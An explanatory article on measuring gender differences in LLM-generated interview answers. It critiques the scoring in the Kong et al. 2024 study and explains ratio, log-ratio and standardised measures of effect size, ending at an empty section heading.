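# Asymmetric gender bias in generated text: measuring and interpreting the size of male-favouring and female-favouring differences

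## How gender differences in generated text are scored

Large language models produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They learn to do this from huge collections of human writing, which contain patterns in how people write about men and women. As a result, a model often drafts a slightly different reference letter or job-interview answer for a woman than for a man.

Most research on gender differences in generated text asks whether they exist and whether they follow familiar stereotypes. *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also reported that the differences were larger on traits where men's answers scored higher than on traits where women's did. This result depends heavily on how the researchers scored the text.

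### The paired-prompt experiment

The basic experiment changes only the person's gender in a request. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design*, an explainer from the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of two loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a man or a woman. If the model's decisions differ consistently, gender (or something the model associates with gender) is the likely reason.

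To generate interview answers, the researcher writes a prompt template with blanks. In *Comparative analysis of gender bias in interview responses*, a master's thesis at the University of Padua, Memon (2026) told a model that a named person was applying for a particular job and then asked it an interview question. Combining 50 men's names and 50 women's names with 60 jobs and 5 questions produced 30,000 prompts. In Memon's English prompts, the first name was the only indication of the applicant's gender. Kong and colleagues strengthened the gender signal by adding a pronoun, asking the model to complete "his" or "her" answer.

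Researchers collect thousands of answers for each gender, score every one, and compare the two groups. They use many names because a name can suggest age or social class as well as gender, so a comparison of one Joseph with one Judith might pick up any of these. They also need many answers because a model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is, and at 0.8, the value in both interview studies, the same prompt sent twice will usually return two different answers.

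Generated text needs some cleaning before it is scored. Memon prints an answer written for Judith, a would-be broker, in which the model followed four sentences about market trends, negotiation and clients' trust with a note to the user, explaining which skills the answer emphasised and offering to refine it. Memon cut such notes because a word counter would otherwise have counted them as Judith's words.

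### Counting words with a dictionary

Kong and colleagues scored their answers with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that psychologists have developed since the 1990s. The current version, LIWC-22, has a dictionary of over 12,000 words, word stems, phrases and emoticons, each assigned to one or more of over 100 categories. The program checks a text against this dictionary and reports the percentage of all its words that fall into each category. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words, which scores 5.0% for positive emotion. Any single score of this kind computed from a text is a *dimension*.

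A single word can count in many dimensions. "Celebrate" is both a positive-emotion word and an achievement word, and "cried" counts in ten dimensions. Some categories also nest inside others, so every anger word is also a negative-emotion word and an emotion word. Gender differences in ten dimensions may therefore represent considerably fewer than ten separate findings.

A few LIWC scores are not percentages of words. Word count is a plain total, and words per sentence is an average. There are also four summary scores, which come from formulas that combine several categories; the program converts the results to percentiles from 1 to 99. The user guide from LIWC explains what they are meant to capture:

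- Analytic reflects formal, logical and hierarchical thinking, which the formula infers from function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). Low-scoring language tends to come across as friendlier.
- Clout reflects the status, confidence or leadership that a speaker displays. It is a separate thing from the power dimension, which counts words about status and hierarchy.
- Authentic is high for spontaneous talk and low for prepared or guarded speech.
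- Tone weighs positive language against negative, and numbers below 50 lean negative.

A Clout score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the words are confident, or that the text is twice as confident as one that scores 30. Kong and colleagues analysed several of these special scores alongside ordinary percentages, so the dimensions they report are not all in the same unit.

It helps to score something by hand. Here is an invented interview answer:

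> I led a small team that won two clients last year. I set clear goals, and we beat them by June. My colleagues say I listen well. When a friend at work was struggling, I helped her finish her report.

The answer has 40 words in four sentences, so its word count is 40 and it averages ten words per sentence. Each word is worth 2.5 percentage points. With some equally invented word lists, the rest of the scoring looks like this:

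| Dimension | Matching words | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | I (four times), my, we, them, her (twice) | 9 | 22.5% |
| Achievement | won, goals, beat | 3 | 7.5% |
| Relationships | team, colleagues, friend | 3 | 7.5% |
| Help | helped | 1 | 2.5% |
| Aggression | beat | 1 | 2.5% |

"Beat" counts twice, and the second count is plainly a mistake because the applicant beat a target, not a person. The help score depends on a single word, so it would have been zero if the applicant had "assisted" the friend and the list had lacked that verb.

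LIWC is proprietary, which makes analyses that use it awkward to inspect or repeat. Memon instead used Empath, an open-source alternative with 200 ready-made categories. Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) built its word lists largely with a neural network, which they trained on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction to learn which words appear in similar contexts. For each category, the team chose a few seed words and collected their nearest neighbours. Three paid crowd workers then rated every candidate, and the team kept a word if at least two of them found it at least weakly related to the category. Like LIWC, Empath scores text by simply counting words. In its documentation, the sentence "he hit the other person" scores 0.2 for violence because one of its five words belongs to that category.

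Fast and colleagues found a high average correlation, 0.906, between Empath's counts and LIWC's across 12 categories that both tools cover, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They chose the seed words for this test to match LIWC's categories as closely as possible, so the result probably overstates somewhat how well Empath's ready-made lists agree with LIWC. The 12 categories include anger and achievement but not aggression, and no others were tested.

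### Agentic, communal and "favouring"

Researchers usually sort these dimensions into *agentic* and *communal*, a distinction from social psychology. Agentic language, which is about achievement, power and assertion, is stereotypically associated with men, and communal language, which is about warmth, help and relationships, with women. Models reproduce something like this division. GENDER.ED describes a test of 24 models in 30 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the speaker's gender. The models associated women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism.

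Researchers use judgement to label dimensions as agentic or communal, and some of their choices are odd. Kong and colleagues gave 21 of their 51 LIWC dimensions one of these labels, and they labelled word count agentic. Memon's twelve agentic dimensions include travelling and confusion, although confusion hardly seems assertive. Her eight communal dimensions include party.

The label also does not determine which group will score higher, which has to be measured. A dimension is *male-favouring* if the texts for men score higher on average, and *female-favouring* if the texts for women do. In Memon's English data, help is a communal dimension, but men's answers scored very slightly higher on it (0.734 against 0.727), a gap well within what chance would produce.

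Here, a difference "favours" the gender with the higher score, whether or not that gender benefits. For example, aggression was the only one of Memon's twelve agentic dimensions on which the English answers for men and women differed by more than chance would readily explain, with an average of 0.626 for men and 0.600 for women. Empath's aggression list includes "lethal", "spite" and "betray". The averages do not show which words on the list made the difference, but few applicants would want a higher score for aggression. A high communal score is not always an advantage either. Kong and colleagues cite research on recommendation letters in which communal words were associated with worse hiring decisions.

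Published papers often don't clearly distinguish which gender scores higher from which gender is favoured. Kong and colleagues describe higher scores for men as bias "in favor of male applicants". Memon at one point calls four communal dimensions "highly biased against females", although women's answers scored higher on all four.

### What the scores miss

A word counter ignores context, so it counts "happy" the same way in "not happy" and misses the joy in "mad for her". In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, Hunter and Grant checked how much this matters by comparing their own coding of 2,771 words of posts from a white nationalist forum with LIWC-22's. The results varied enormously between categories. LIWC tagged personal pronouns almost perfectly, but only 139 of the 280 words it tagged as auxiliary verbs were being used as auxiliary verbs. Nearly all the words it tagged as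 power words belonged in that category, but it tagged only 61 of the 134 that Hunter and Grant thought it should have. It missed "fight", for instance, which was not on its list.

The sample had only eight users, and extremist posts are very different from job interviews, so these error rates should not be applied to generated interview answers, though the same kinds of error probably occur there.

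LIWC's own defence is that mistakes matter less as the amount of text grows, since a happy writer who uses "mad" will use other happy words too. Its guidance is to treat any text under 25 to 50 words with some scepticism. Judith's answer has 76 words, so one word more or less moves a score by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of that noise.

Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every answer, though, and different types of error affect a comparison differently. Suppose that power words make up 1.0% of men's answers and 0.8% of women's, and that the dictionary misses half of them in both groups. The measured averages are 0.5% and 0.4%, so the gap has halved, but men's answers still score a quarter higher. If the dictionary instead misses nothing but wrongly counts an extra 0.5% of words in both groups, the averages become 1.5% and 1.3%, and men's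 answers score only about 15% higher. When errors are uneven between the groups, the dictionary can produce a gender difference in power language where there is none. This would happen if a model tended to use one power word for men and a different one equally often for women, and only one of the two was on the list.

LIWC's manual reports correlations of only about .05 to .40 between its emotion scores and people's own reports of what they feel. Generated answers can't be checked this way because there is no real person to ask. A higher emotion score for women's answers means that those answers contain more words from the emotion list, and any claim about how the model represents women needs more evidence.

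### Count, direction and size

Once every answer has its scores, a researcher can ask how many dimensions differ between men and women, which group scores higher on them, and how large the differences are. For example, a hypothetical model might show gender differences on ten of twenty dimensions, with women's answers scoring 3% higher than men's on eight and men's answers scoring 30% higher on two. A researcher could describe this model as favouring women by counting the differences, or as favouring men by comparing their sizes. The 2024 finding about interview answers concerns only size, so it could hold even for a model whose differences mostly favour women.

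## The interview study that reported stronger male-favouring differences

Kong and colleagues published their study at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which were all widely used at the time. Newer models have since replaced all three and may behave differently.

### How the experiment worked

Each prompt combined a name, a job and an interview question. The name and the added pronoun always indicated the same gender, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

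The names came from the US Social Security Administration's list of the most popular names of the past century. The 60 jobs came from WinoBias and Winogender, two datasets for testing for gender bias in how language software interprets pronouns, such as matching "she" to a nurse rather than a surgeon. Kong and colleagues classified 30 of the jobs as male-dominated, including plumber, surgeon and CEO, and 30 as female-dominated, including nurse, librarian and cashier. A job counted as female-dominated if women made up at least 50% of its workers, according to the datasets.

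The five questions are standard in real interviews. They ask applicants to introduce themselves, describe a strength, describe a weakness, explain why the employer should hire them, and describe a failure and how they handled it.

Kong and colleagues do not report the number of answers generated. They write that they used "the 70 most popular names for males and females", which could mean 70 names for each gender or 70 in total. If they generated one answer for every combination of name, job and question, each model wrote 42,000 answers in the first case or 21,000 in the second.

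Kong and colleagues chose their 51 LIWC dimensions after reviewing earlier research, but their list has only 44 entries. It includes 18 of the 21 stereotype labels (ten agentic and eight communal). Common verbs appear in the results but not on the list. Emotion is on the list without a label, although they discuss it as part of the communal stereotype. A reader therefore can't reconstruct the exact set of dimensions behind the results.

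To compare men's and women's answers, they used the Mann-Whitney U test. For a given dimension, this test ranks all the answers by score and checks whether one gender's answers tend to rank higher than chance would readily explain. If they do, the difference is *statistically significant*. Kong and colleagues ran the test on each model's answers as a whole, and then separately for each question and for each job. The design implies the following numbers, assuming one answer per prompt and a test of all 51 dimensions each time:

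| Level of comparison | Tests | Answers per gender (if 70 names each) | Answers per gender (if 35 names each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 153 | 21,000 | 10,500 |
| Model and question | 765 | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Model and job | 9,180 | 350 | 175 |

With thousands of answers on each side, the test can detect very small differences, so a statistically significant difference is not necessarily large.

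### Which dimensions favoured men and which favoured women

Men's answers were longer and had longer sentences. They also scored higher on risk, achievement, acquire (words about getting things) and fulfil (words about satisfaction). Women's answers contained more pronouns of all kinds, more common verbs and more adverbs. They also scored higher on social and emotional language, need (words about necessity) and want (words about desire).

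Kong and colleagues conclude that these differences align strongly with gender stereotypes. They point to men's higher scores for power, achievement and analytical thinking, and women's for personal pronouns, politeness and emotion. This fits the agentic and communal division well, but the division does not cover all their findings. They give no stereotype label to acquire, fulfil, words per sentence or adverbs. Their claim about intensity is based on all the male-favouring and female-favouring dimensions, including those without a label, so they are not claiming that agentic differences are larger than communal ones.

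The direction of the differences was fairly stable across the three models and the five questions. For example, a dimension that favoured men in one model usually favoured men in the other two. This suggests that the differences do not come from one company's training methods or one badly worded question.

However, two of the five questions, on strengths and weaknesses, drew much the same kind of answer. Kong and colleagues were surprised that these two questions gave such similar results, so three of them read a random selection of the answers about weaknesses. Almost 98% of those answers emphasised the applicant's strengths, with "weaknesses" such as perfectionism or attention to detail. The agreement between the two questions is therefore weak evidence that the pattern holds across different kinds of answer.

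### Differences between jobs

The number of significant differences varied by job, with painter, advisor, planner and carpenter among the highest. Kong and colleagues report that most of the top-ranked jobs were male-dominated, though planner is on their female-dominated list. They also sorted the jobs into ten categories, such as healthcare and law, and found that male-dominated categories tended to have more differences.

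The second pattern looks inconsistent. The study lists food and hospitality, administrative and support, and law and public safety among the categories with higher rates of significant differences. Law and public safety is mostly male-dominated, but the study classifies nine of the eleven jobs in the other two categories as female-dominated.

They also measured how far the differences in each job followed stereotypes, using the share that fell on dimensions with a stereotype label for the relevant gender. Job categories with more significant differences tended to have a higher share. The text gives no figure for the strength of this correlation, and with only ten categories, one or two unusual ones could strongly influence it.

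The type of job also affected the language. Answers for trades and manual labour scored high on risk, those for law and for business scored high on power, and those for healthcare and education scored high on social behaviour. Kong and colleagues interpret this as the models giving applicants a stereotypical persona, but some of it probably comes from the work itself, since firefighting applicants of any gender have good reason to mention danger.

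Comparisons between men and women within the same job category are better evidence of gender bias because the work is the same. For example, Kong and colleagues found that women's answers scored higher on emotion and affiliation (words about belonging with others) in administrative and support jobs, and men's answers scored higher on risk in law and public safety.

### What the claim about intensity rests on

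The finding that male-favouring differences were larger takes up one short paragraph and one panel of a figure. Kong and colleagues describe the panel as showing "the relative difference in the mean LIWC score ratios" between male and female applicants. They included only the combinations of model and question in which a difference was significant. With three models and five questions, a single dimension could contribute up to 15 differences to the comparison.

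In the paragraph, they write that male-favouring dimensions "tend to have larger differences". In the figure's caption, they make the stronger claim that the intensity is "much higher" for male applicants. Neither includes a number.

The study also gives no formula, and its description fits several. A "mean score ratio" could be men's average score divided by women's, or it could be an average of several such ratios across models and questions. The "relative difference" could be the ratio's distance from 1, the score gap as a percentage of the lower score, or something else.

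The choice could affect the result. Suppose Kong and colleagues divided men's average by women's and measured the distance from 1. A dimension on which men score twice as high has a ratio of 2, which is 1 away from equality, while one on which women score twice as high has a ratio of 0.5, only 0.5 away. This method would make male-favouring differences look larger even if the two sides were balanced. They may well have used a method that avoids the problem, but their description doesn't rule this one out.

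Word frequency could also affect the comparison, because ratios tend to be larger for rare words than for common ones. The male-favouring dimensions include narrow topics such as risk and fulfil, while the female-favouring ones include pronouns and common verbs, which appear in nearly every sentence. But need and want are also narrow topics, and both favoured women, so rarity would not necessarily inflate only the male-favouring ratios.

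Keeping only the statistically significant differences can distort their average size, and the distortion may differ between male-favouring and female-favouring differences.

### More differences favoured women

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues report what share of the dimensions favoured women for each model and question:

| Model | Introduction | Strength | Weakness | Why hire you | Failure | Mean |
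|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | .750 | .556 | .375 | .875 | .706 | .652 |
| GPT-3.5 | .619 | .455 | .833 | .500 | .769 | .635 |
| GPT-4 | .722 | .750 | .667 | .667 | .688 | .699 |

These appear to be shares of the significant dimensions only. They can't be shares of all 51, because no whole number out of 51 gives a value such as .750.

Women's answers scored higher on most of the significant dimensions in 12 of the 15 combinations. Men's answers did so in two (Claude's about weaknesses and GPT-3.5's about strengths), and one combination was evenly split. On average, roughly two-thirds of the significant differences in each model favoured women. The male-favouring differences were fewer but larger.

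It is hard to say which of these matters more overall. GPT-4's average share of .699 means there were about 2.3 female-favouring differences for every male-favouring one, so the male-favouring differences would have to be about 2.3 times as large, on average, for the two totals to be equal. For GPT-3.5 the figure is about 1.7. The text gives no numbers for intensity, so a reader can't tell whether the male-favouring differences were that much larger for either model. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because many of the dimensions overlap.

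The shares vary a lot between questions, from .375 to .875 for Claude alone. This is compatible with the finding that dimensions kept the same direction, because a dimension can favour women slightly on every question but be significant on only some of them, which changes the share.

The shares also indicate roughly how many dimensions were involved. Claude's share for the failure question, .706, fits only 12 out of 17, 24 out of 34 or 36 out of 51, so that combination had 5, 10 or 15 male-favouring dimensions. If it had 5, a single extreme dimension could dominate the average. For example, if men's answers scored 5% higher on four dimensions and 80% higher on a fifth, the average difference would be 20%, four times the typical one.

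### What is missing from the text

The paper's text doesn't give the scores or ratios for individual dimensions, so that average is hard to check. Readers can't tell from the text whether male-favouring differences were larger on all dimensions or only on one or two, such as risk. They also can't tell whether "much higher" means 50% against 10%, or 6% against 3%. The first would be a substantial difference in how the models wrote about men and women, but someone reading the answers might not notice the second.

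Kong and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, which would show how much the ratios might change with different names or a fresh batch of answers. They don't report a test of the asymmetry itself either. Each Mann-Whitney test compares men's and women's answers on one dimension, so even hundreds of significant results would not show that the male-favouring differences are larger than the female-favouring ones. A test of that would have to allow for the overlap between dimensions and for the same dimension appearing repeatedly across models and questions, because treating every difference as independent evidence would make the asymmetry look more certain than it is.

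The text mentions no significance threshold and no correction for running many tests. With the usual 5% threshold and no correction, about 38 of the 765 tests by model and question would be significant by chance even if the models wrote identically for men and women.

Chance can't explain the results as a whole, though. There were at least 143 significant differences (the sum of the smallest whole numbers that fit the shares in the table above), far more than 38. Some of these are probably false positives, but the models very likely did write differently for men and women. The missing correction is a bigger problem for claims about particular dimensions and for the comparison of intensity, which depends on which differences passed the test.

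Repeating the study exactly would be difficult because Kong and colleagues do not specify which of Anthropic's several Sonnet models they tested, and they provide no link to their data or code. Memon repeated the design in 2026 but used a different model, DeepSeek, and a different dictionary, so her results can't show how large the original differences were. Anyone who had the original averages could work this out without generating new answers, by recalculating the intensity of every difference on whatever scale they preferred. There would be 1,530 averages, two for each of the 51 dimensions in each of the 15 combinations.

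## Turning two average scores into a ratio

Suppose that power words make up 1.0% of men's answers on average and 0.8% of women's. If M is the men's average and F is the women's, a researcher can express the size of this gap in at least four ways:

- The *score ratio*, M/F, is 1.25. It equals 1 when the two averages are the same.
- The *percentage difference*, (M − F)/F, is 25%. This is the score ratio minus 1.
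- The *log ratio*, ln(M/F), is 0.223. The natural logarithm of a number is the power of e (about 2.718) that produces it. The log ratio is 0 when the averages are the same.
- The difference as a percentage of the two groups' average, (M − F) divided by (M + F)/2, is 22.2%.

None of these depends on units, so writing 1.0% as 0.01 changes nothing. The last three nearly agree when the gap is small, but they move apart as it grows:

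| Higher score | Score ratio | Percentage difference | Log ratio | Difference as % of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's, 4 times | 4 | +300% | +1.386 | +120% |
| Men's, 2 times | 2 | +100% | +0.693 | +66.7% |
| Men's, 1.25 times | 1.25 | +25% | +0.223 | +22.2% |
| Women's, 1.25 times | 0.8 | −20% | −0.223 | −22.2% |
| Women's, 2 times | 0.5 | −50% | −0.693 | −66.7% |
| Women's, 4 times | 0.25 | −75% | −1.386 | −120% |

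*Intensity* is the size of a difference regardless of direction, so to get it a researcher drops the plus or minus sign.

### How the scale can create an asymmetry

The percentage differences in the table are lopsided because male-favouring score ratios can take any value above 1, while female-favouring ones can only fall between 0 and 1.

A perfectly balanced model might favour men on three dimensions, by factors of 1.25, 2 and 4, and women on three others by the same factors. As a percentage of the women's averages, the mean difference is 142% on the male-favouring side and 48% on the female-favouring side, so the male-favouring differences look almost three times as large. Dividing by the men's averages instead would reverse the result.

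If one group scores k times as high as the other, the percentage difference is k − 1 when that group is men and (k − 1)/k when it is women. The same ratio between the scores therefore produces a difference k times as large when it favours men. This makes the male-favouring difference only 5% larger when k = 1.05, but three times as large when k = 3.

This matters for the 2024 interview study, whose formula is unknown. Kong and colleagues found "much higher" intensity for men. A lopsided scale could explain a good deal of that difference if several of the study's score ratios were 2 or more, but it could not explain the difference if most were close to 1.

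The same problem arises with any comparison that has no natural baseline. *What is a percentage difference?* (Cole and Altman, 2017) gives the average heights of British 20-year-olds as 177.3 cm for men and 163.6 cm for women. Men are therefore 8.4% taller than women, but women are 7.7% shorter than men. When someone measures the same thing twice, the earlier measurement is the obvious one to divide by, but there is no equivalent reason to divide by one gender's score rather than the other's.

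Dividing the difference between the two scores by their average treats men and women evenly, as the log ratio does. So does always dividing the difference by the lower score.

### The case for the log ratio

The best-known argument for the log ratio comes from economics. Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia (1980), in *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?*, a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1985, start with two goods that cost 200 and 250 Finnish marks. The second is 25% more expensive than the first, but the first is only 20% cheaper than the second. They wanted a measure of relative change with three properties:

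- It is *symmetric*, so swapping the two numbers changes only the sign.
- It is *additive*, so the change from x to y plus the change from y to z equals the change from x to z.
- It is *normed*, so it matches the ordinary percentage difference when the change is very small.

They proved that only the log ratio has all three. The proof starts from the requirement that units should not matter. If multiplying both numbers by the same factor leaves the measure unchanged, the measure must be some function H of their ratio.

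The key step uses additivity. Let p be the ratio of y to x and q the ratio of z to y. The ratio of z to x is then p × q, so additivity requires that

H(p × q) = H(p) + H(q).

H must turn multiplication into addition. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the natural logarithm, c × ln. When p and q are written as powers of e, multiplying them adds their exponents, so H plotted against the exponent must be a straight line through zero, with slope c.

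The requirement that the measure be normed then fixes c at 1. Decibels, for example, are a multiple of the log ratio, so they are symmetric and additive but not normed. Symmetry follows from additivity, because the changes from x to y and from y back to x must add up to zero.

Symmetry is essential for comparing men with women. Additivity is less obviously necessary, but it helps when a researcher wants to split a difference into parts. Suppose that men's answers are 10% longer than women's and that achievement words make up a 10% larger share of them. Men's answers then contain 21% more achievement words, not 20%. The log ratios do add up, since 0.0953 + 0.0953 = 0.1906. Additivity would also help in an experiment with a third set of prompts that didn't specify gender, because the gap between men and the neutral prompts plus the gap between the neutral prompts and women would equal the whole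 gap.

The log ratio is often close to the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their average. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* reports that the two measures agree quite well even when one number is two or three times the other. For larger gaps the two measures diverge, because the difference cannot exceed 200% of the average, while the log ratio has no upper limit.

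Multiplying a log ratio by 100 makes it easier to read. In *Percentage differences, symmetry, and natural logarithms* (2017), Cole and Altman do this with the heights and get 8.04% in both directions. This scale works less well for large differences. A log ratio of 1, or "100%" on this scale, means one score is 171% higher than the other, as *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* points out.

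*Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for scientists, recommends the plain ratio over both the percentage increase and the difference as a percentage of the average. This is good advice for reporting a single dimension, since "1.25 times as high" is hard to misread. But plain ratios are poorly suited to averaging, because ratios of 2 and 0.5 represent equal and opposite differences but average to 1.25 instead of 1.

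A researcher can get the benefits of both by averaging the log ratios and then converting the average back to a ratio. For example, if the male-favouring dimensions have an average intensity of 0.10 on the log scale, men's scores on them are typically about 1.105 times as high as women's.

### A ratio of averages or an average of ratios

The score ratio compares the average score of all the men's answers with the average score of all the women's. A researcher could instead pair up the answers, such as Joseph's and Judith's for the same job and question, calculate a ratio for each pair and average those ratios. The two methods can give very different results.

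If the man's answer scores 2 and the woman's scores 1 in one pair, and the scores are reversed in a second pair, both genders average 1.5 and the ratio of the average scores is 1. But dividing the man's score by the woman's in each pair gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so men seem to score 25% higher. If the researcher divides women's scores by men's instead, women seem to score 25% higher.

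Averaging the logs of the pair ratios avoids this contradiction, but converting the result back gives a ratio of *geometric* means instead of ordinary averages, as *Sample Size Requirements for Studies of Treatment Effects on Beta-Cell Function* explains for medical data. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For the same ordinary average, it is lower when the numbers are more spread out. Suppose that two women's answers both score 1 and two men's answers score 0.5 and 1.5. The ordinary averages are equal, but the men's geometric mean is only 0.87, so the ratio would make the women's answers appear to score higher when they only vary less.

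Pair ratios also cannot be calculated when the woman's answer scores zero, which happens often in short texts. The ratio of the two overall averages is usually the better choice.

### How precise is the ratio?

A fresh batch of answers would give slightly different averages and so a slightly different ratio. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2008), in *The ratio of means method as an alternative to mean differences*, give a formula for this uncertainty, which they developed for combining medical trials. It works on the log scale. If s is the standard deviation of a group's scores (how much they typically vary around the average) and n is the number of answers, then

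variance of ln(M/F) ≈ s_M²/(n_M × M²) + s_F²/(n_F × F²).

The formula has one term for each group. The variance of a group's average, M, is s²/n, and a small change in M changes ln M by roughly that change divided by M, so the variance of ln M is roughly s²/(n × M²). The formula has the two terms added together, and adding them assumes that the groups are independent.

Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2020), in *Estimation in meta-analyses of response ratios*, write the same formula using the *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Each term is the squared coefficient of variation divided by the number of answers. The ratio will therefore be imprecise for a dimension on which scores vary a lot relative to their average.

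To return to the power words, suppose that there are 2,000 answers for each gender, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for men and 1.2 for women. The calculation has four steps:

1. The coefficients of variation are 1.5/1.0 and 1.2/0.8, which are both 1.5.
2. The variance is 2.25/2,000 + 2.25/2,000 = 0.00225. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.047.
3. The 95% interval for the log ratio is 0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or 0.130 to 0.316.
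4. Converting back gives a score ratio of 1.25 with an interval from 1.14 to 1.37.

Men's answers therefore score between 14% and 37% higher, which is quite a wide range for 4,000 answers. With 200 answers for each gender, the interval would run from 0.93 to 1.68, so the data would be compatible with no difference.

Friedrich and colleagues tested their method on simulated trials and found that it performed about as well as the standard alternatives, but the standard deviation in their simulations was never more than 70% of the control group's mean. In short texts, the standard deviation is larger than the mean on many dimensions, as it is here. Having thousands of answers should offset much of this greater variation, but the simulations do not show that directly.

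A bigger problem is that generated answers are not fully independent. If a model writes unusually forceful answers for one name, 300 answers for that name provide less information than 300 answers for different names would, so the formula gives an interval that is too narrow. But men's and women's answers also share the same jobs and questions, so their averages tend to rise and fall together, and ignoring this makes the interval too wide.

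The *bootstrap* can deal with both problems. In the simplest version, a computer draws 2,000 answers at random from the 2,000 men's answers, returning each one before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. It does the same for the women's answers, then calculates the log ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To allow for the names, the researcher draws names instead of single answers and keeps all the answers for each name drawn. To allow for the shared jobs, the researcher draws jobs and keeps both genders' answers for each one.

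### When ratios fail

If women's answers contain no words from a category, F is zero and the score ratio is undefined. If men's answers contain none, the ratio is zero but its logarithm is undefined. Averages of exactly zero are rare with thousands of answers, but averages close to zero are common, and dividing by such a small number can produce a very large ratio by chance.

Bakbergenuly and colleagues report that the usual advice is to use a log ratio only if at least one group's average is three or more times its standard error. They argue that using one is safer if both averages are well above zero. For a rare category, if all the answers are equally long and each contains at most one word from the category, an average reaches three times its standard error when about nine answers contain such a word. Nine such answers for each gender would still be very little evidence, because the score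 ratio would be 1 but its 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.5.

A tempting fix is to add a small constant to every score before taking logs. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, show why this is risky. Suppose that men average 0.2% on some dimension and women 0.1%, so the true log ratio is 0.693. Adding 1 to both averages gives very different results depending on the units:

| Units | Men | Women | Log ratio after adding 1 |
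|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of words | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Percentage of words | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.087 |
| Words per 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 0.647 |

The problem is worse when a researcher adds the constant to each answer's score and then averages the logs. Chen and Roth proved that if one group has more zeros than the other, changing the units can make the difference as large or as small as anyone likes. They also reanalysed papers from a leading economics journal that had used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as switching from proportions to percentages does, changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

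Choosing a tiny constant does not help, because it puts most of the weight on whether a score is above zero (*Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models*, 2022). With a constant of 0.0001, going from no power words to one in an 80-word answer raises the log score by 9.4, while going from one to two raises it by only 0.7.

As one alternative, Chen and Roth suggest dividing the difference between the two averages by the baseline average. This is the percentage difference, and it works even if most individual answers score zero. The log ratio of the two averages has the same advantage and is also symmetric.

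A ratio of two scores makes sense only if zero means "none", as it does for word counts and percentages of words. That rules out ratios of LIWC's percentile summary scores, three of which (Analytic, Clout and Authentic) are among Kong and colleagues' dimensions. For these scores, a difference is safer than a ratio. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th gives a ratio of 1.2, while moving from the 90th to the 99th gives only 1.1, even though the second move is about four times as large on the bell curve LIWC uses to calculate its percentiles.

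### Raw and standardised differences

The simplest measure is the *raw difference*, M − F. For power words it is 0.2 percentage points, or about one extra power word in every six 80-word answers, which may be too few for a reader to notice. It is also true that men's answers contain 25% more power words, but that percentage doesn't show how few extra words there are.

The *standardised difference*, or Cohen's d, is the raw difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the variation within the two groups. With equal group sizes and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2, the pooled standard deviation is √((1.5² + 1.2²)/2) = 1.36, so d is 0.2/1.36 = 0.15. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A d of 0.15 means the two groups' scores overlap heavily, even though one average is a quarter higher than the other.

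The same d can correspond to very different ratios. In Friedrich and colleagues' simulations, a d of 0.5 corresponded to a ratio of 1.05 when the standard deviation was 10% of the control group's mean, but 1.35 when it was 70%. The ratio for a given d depends a lot on how common a dimension's words are.

The choice of measure can even reverse a finding about asymmetry. Suppose that pronouns make up 14% of men's answers and 15% of women's, with a standard deviation of 4 for both. Here is how that female-favouring difference compares with the male-favouring one in power words:

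| Measure | Power words (favour men) | Pronouns (favour women) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0.223 | 0.069 | By what factor do the averages differ? |
| Raw difference | 0.2 points | 1.0 point | How many more of these words are there? |
| Standardised difference | 0.15 | 0.25 | How large is the gap compared with the usual variation between answers? |

The male-favouring difference is about three times as large as the female-favouring one on the log scale, but the female-favouring difference is five times as large in percentage points. Both comparisons are correct, so if a researcher reports only one, the choice of scale determines which side's differences appear larger.

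Raw differences can't be averaged across dimensions measured in different units, such as word count and the percentage of power words. Standardised differences can, but they depend on the mix of prompts. An experiment with only one job would probably produce less varied answers than one with 60, so d would be larger for the same gap between the averages.

Other measures fall between the raw difference and the ratio. In *On Absolute and Relative Change*, Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020) describe a family of them, including one that divides the difference by the square root of the starting value. They apply it to a company with five sales channels. The channel that scores highest, with sales up from 80 to 135, has neither the largest increase in units nor the largest percentage increase. They conclude that the right balance between absolute and relative change depends heavily on the context.

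For generated text, the choice between a ratio and a difference depends partly on how gender affects the model's writing. Friedrich and colleagues recommend a ratio if an effect multiplies the baseline and a difference if it adds a fixed amount. Suppose that power words make up 2.0% of women's answers for manager jobs and 0.4% for nursing jobs. If the model uses 25% more of them for men in every job, they will make up 2.5% and 0.5% of men's answers, a ratio of 1.25 in both cases. If it instead adds the same extra phrase to men's answers in every job, the difference will stay roughly constant and the ratio will be much larger for nursing jobs. With 60 jobs, a researcher can check whether the ratio or the difference varies less from job to job.

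## Why rarely used words give large ratios

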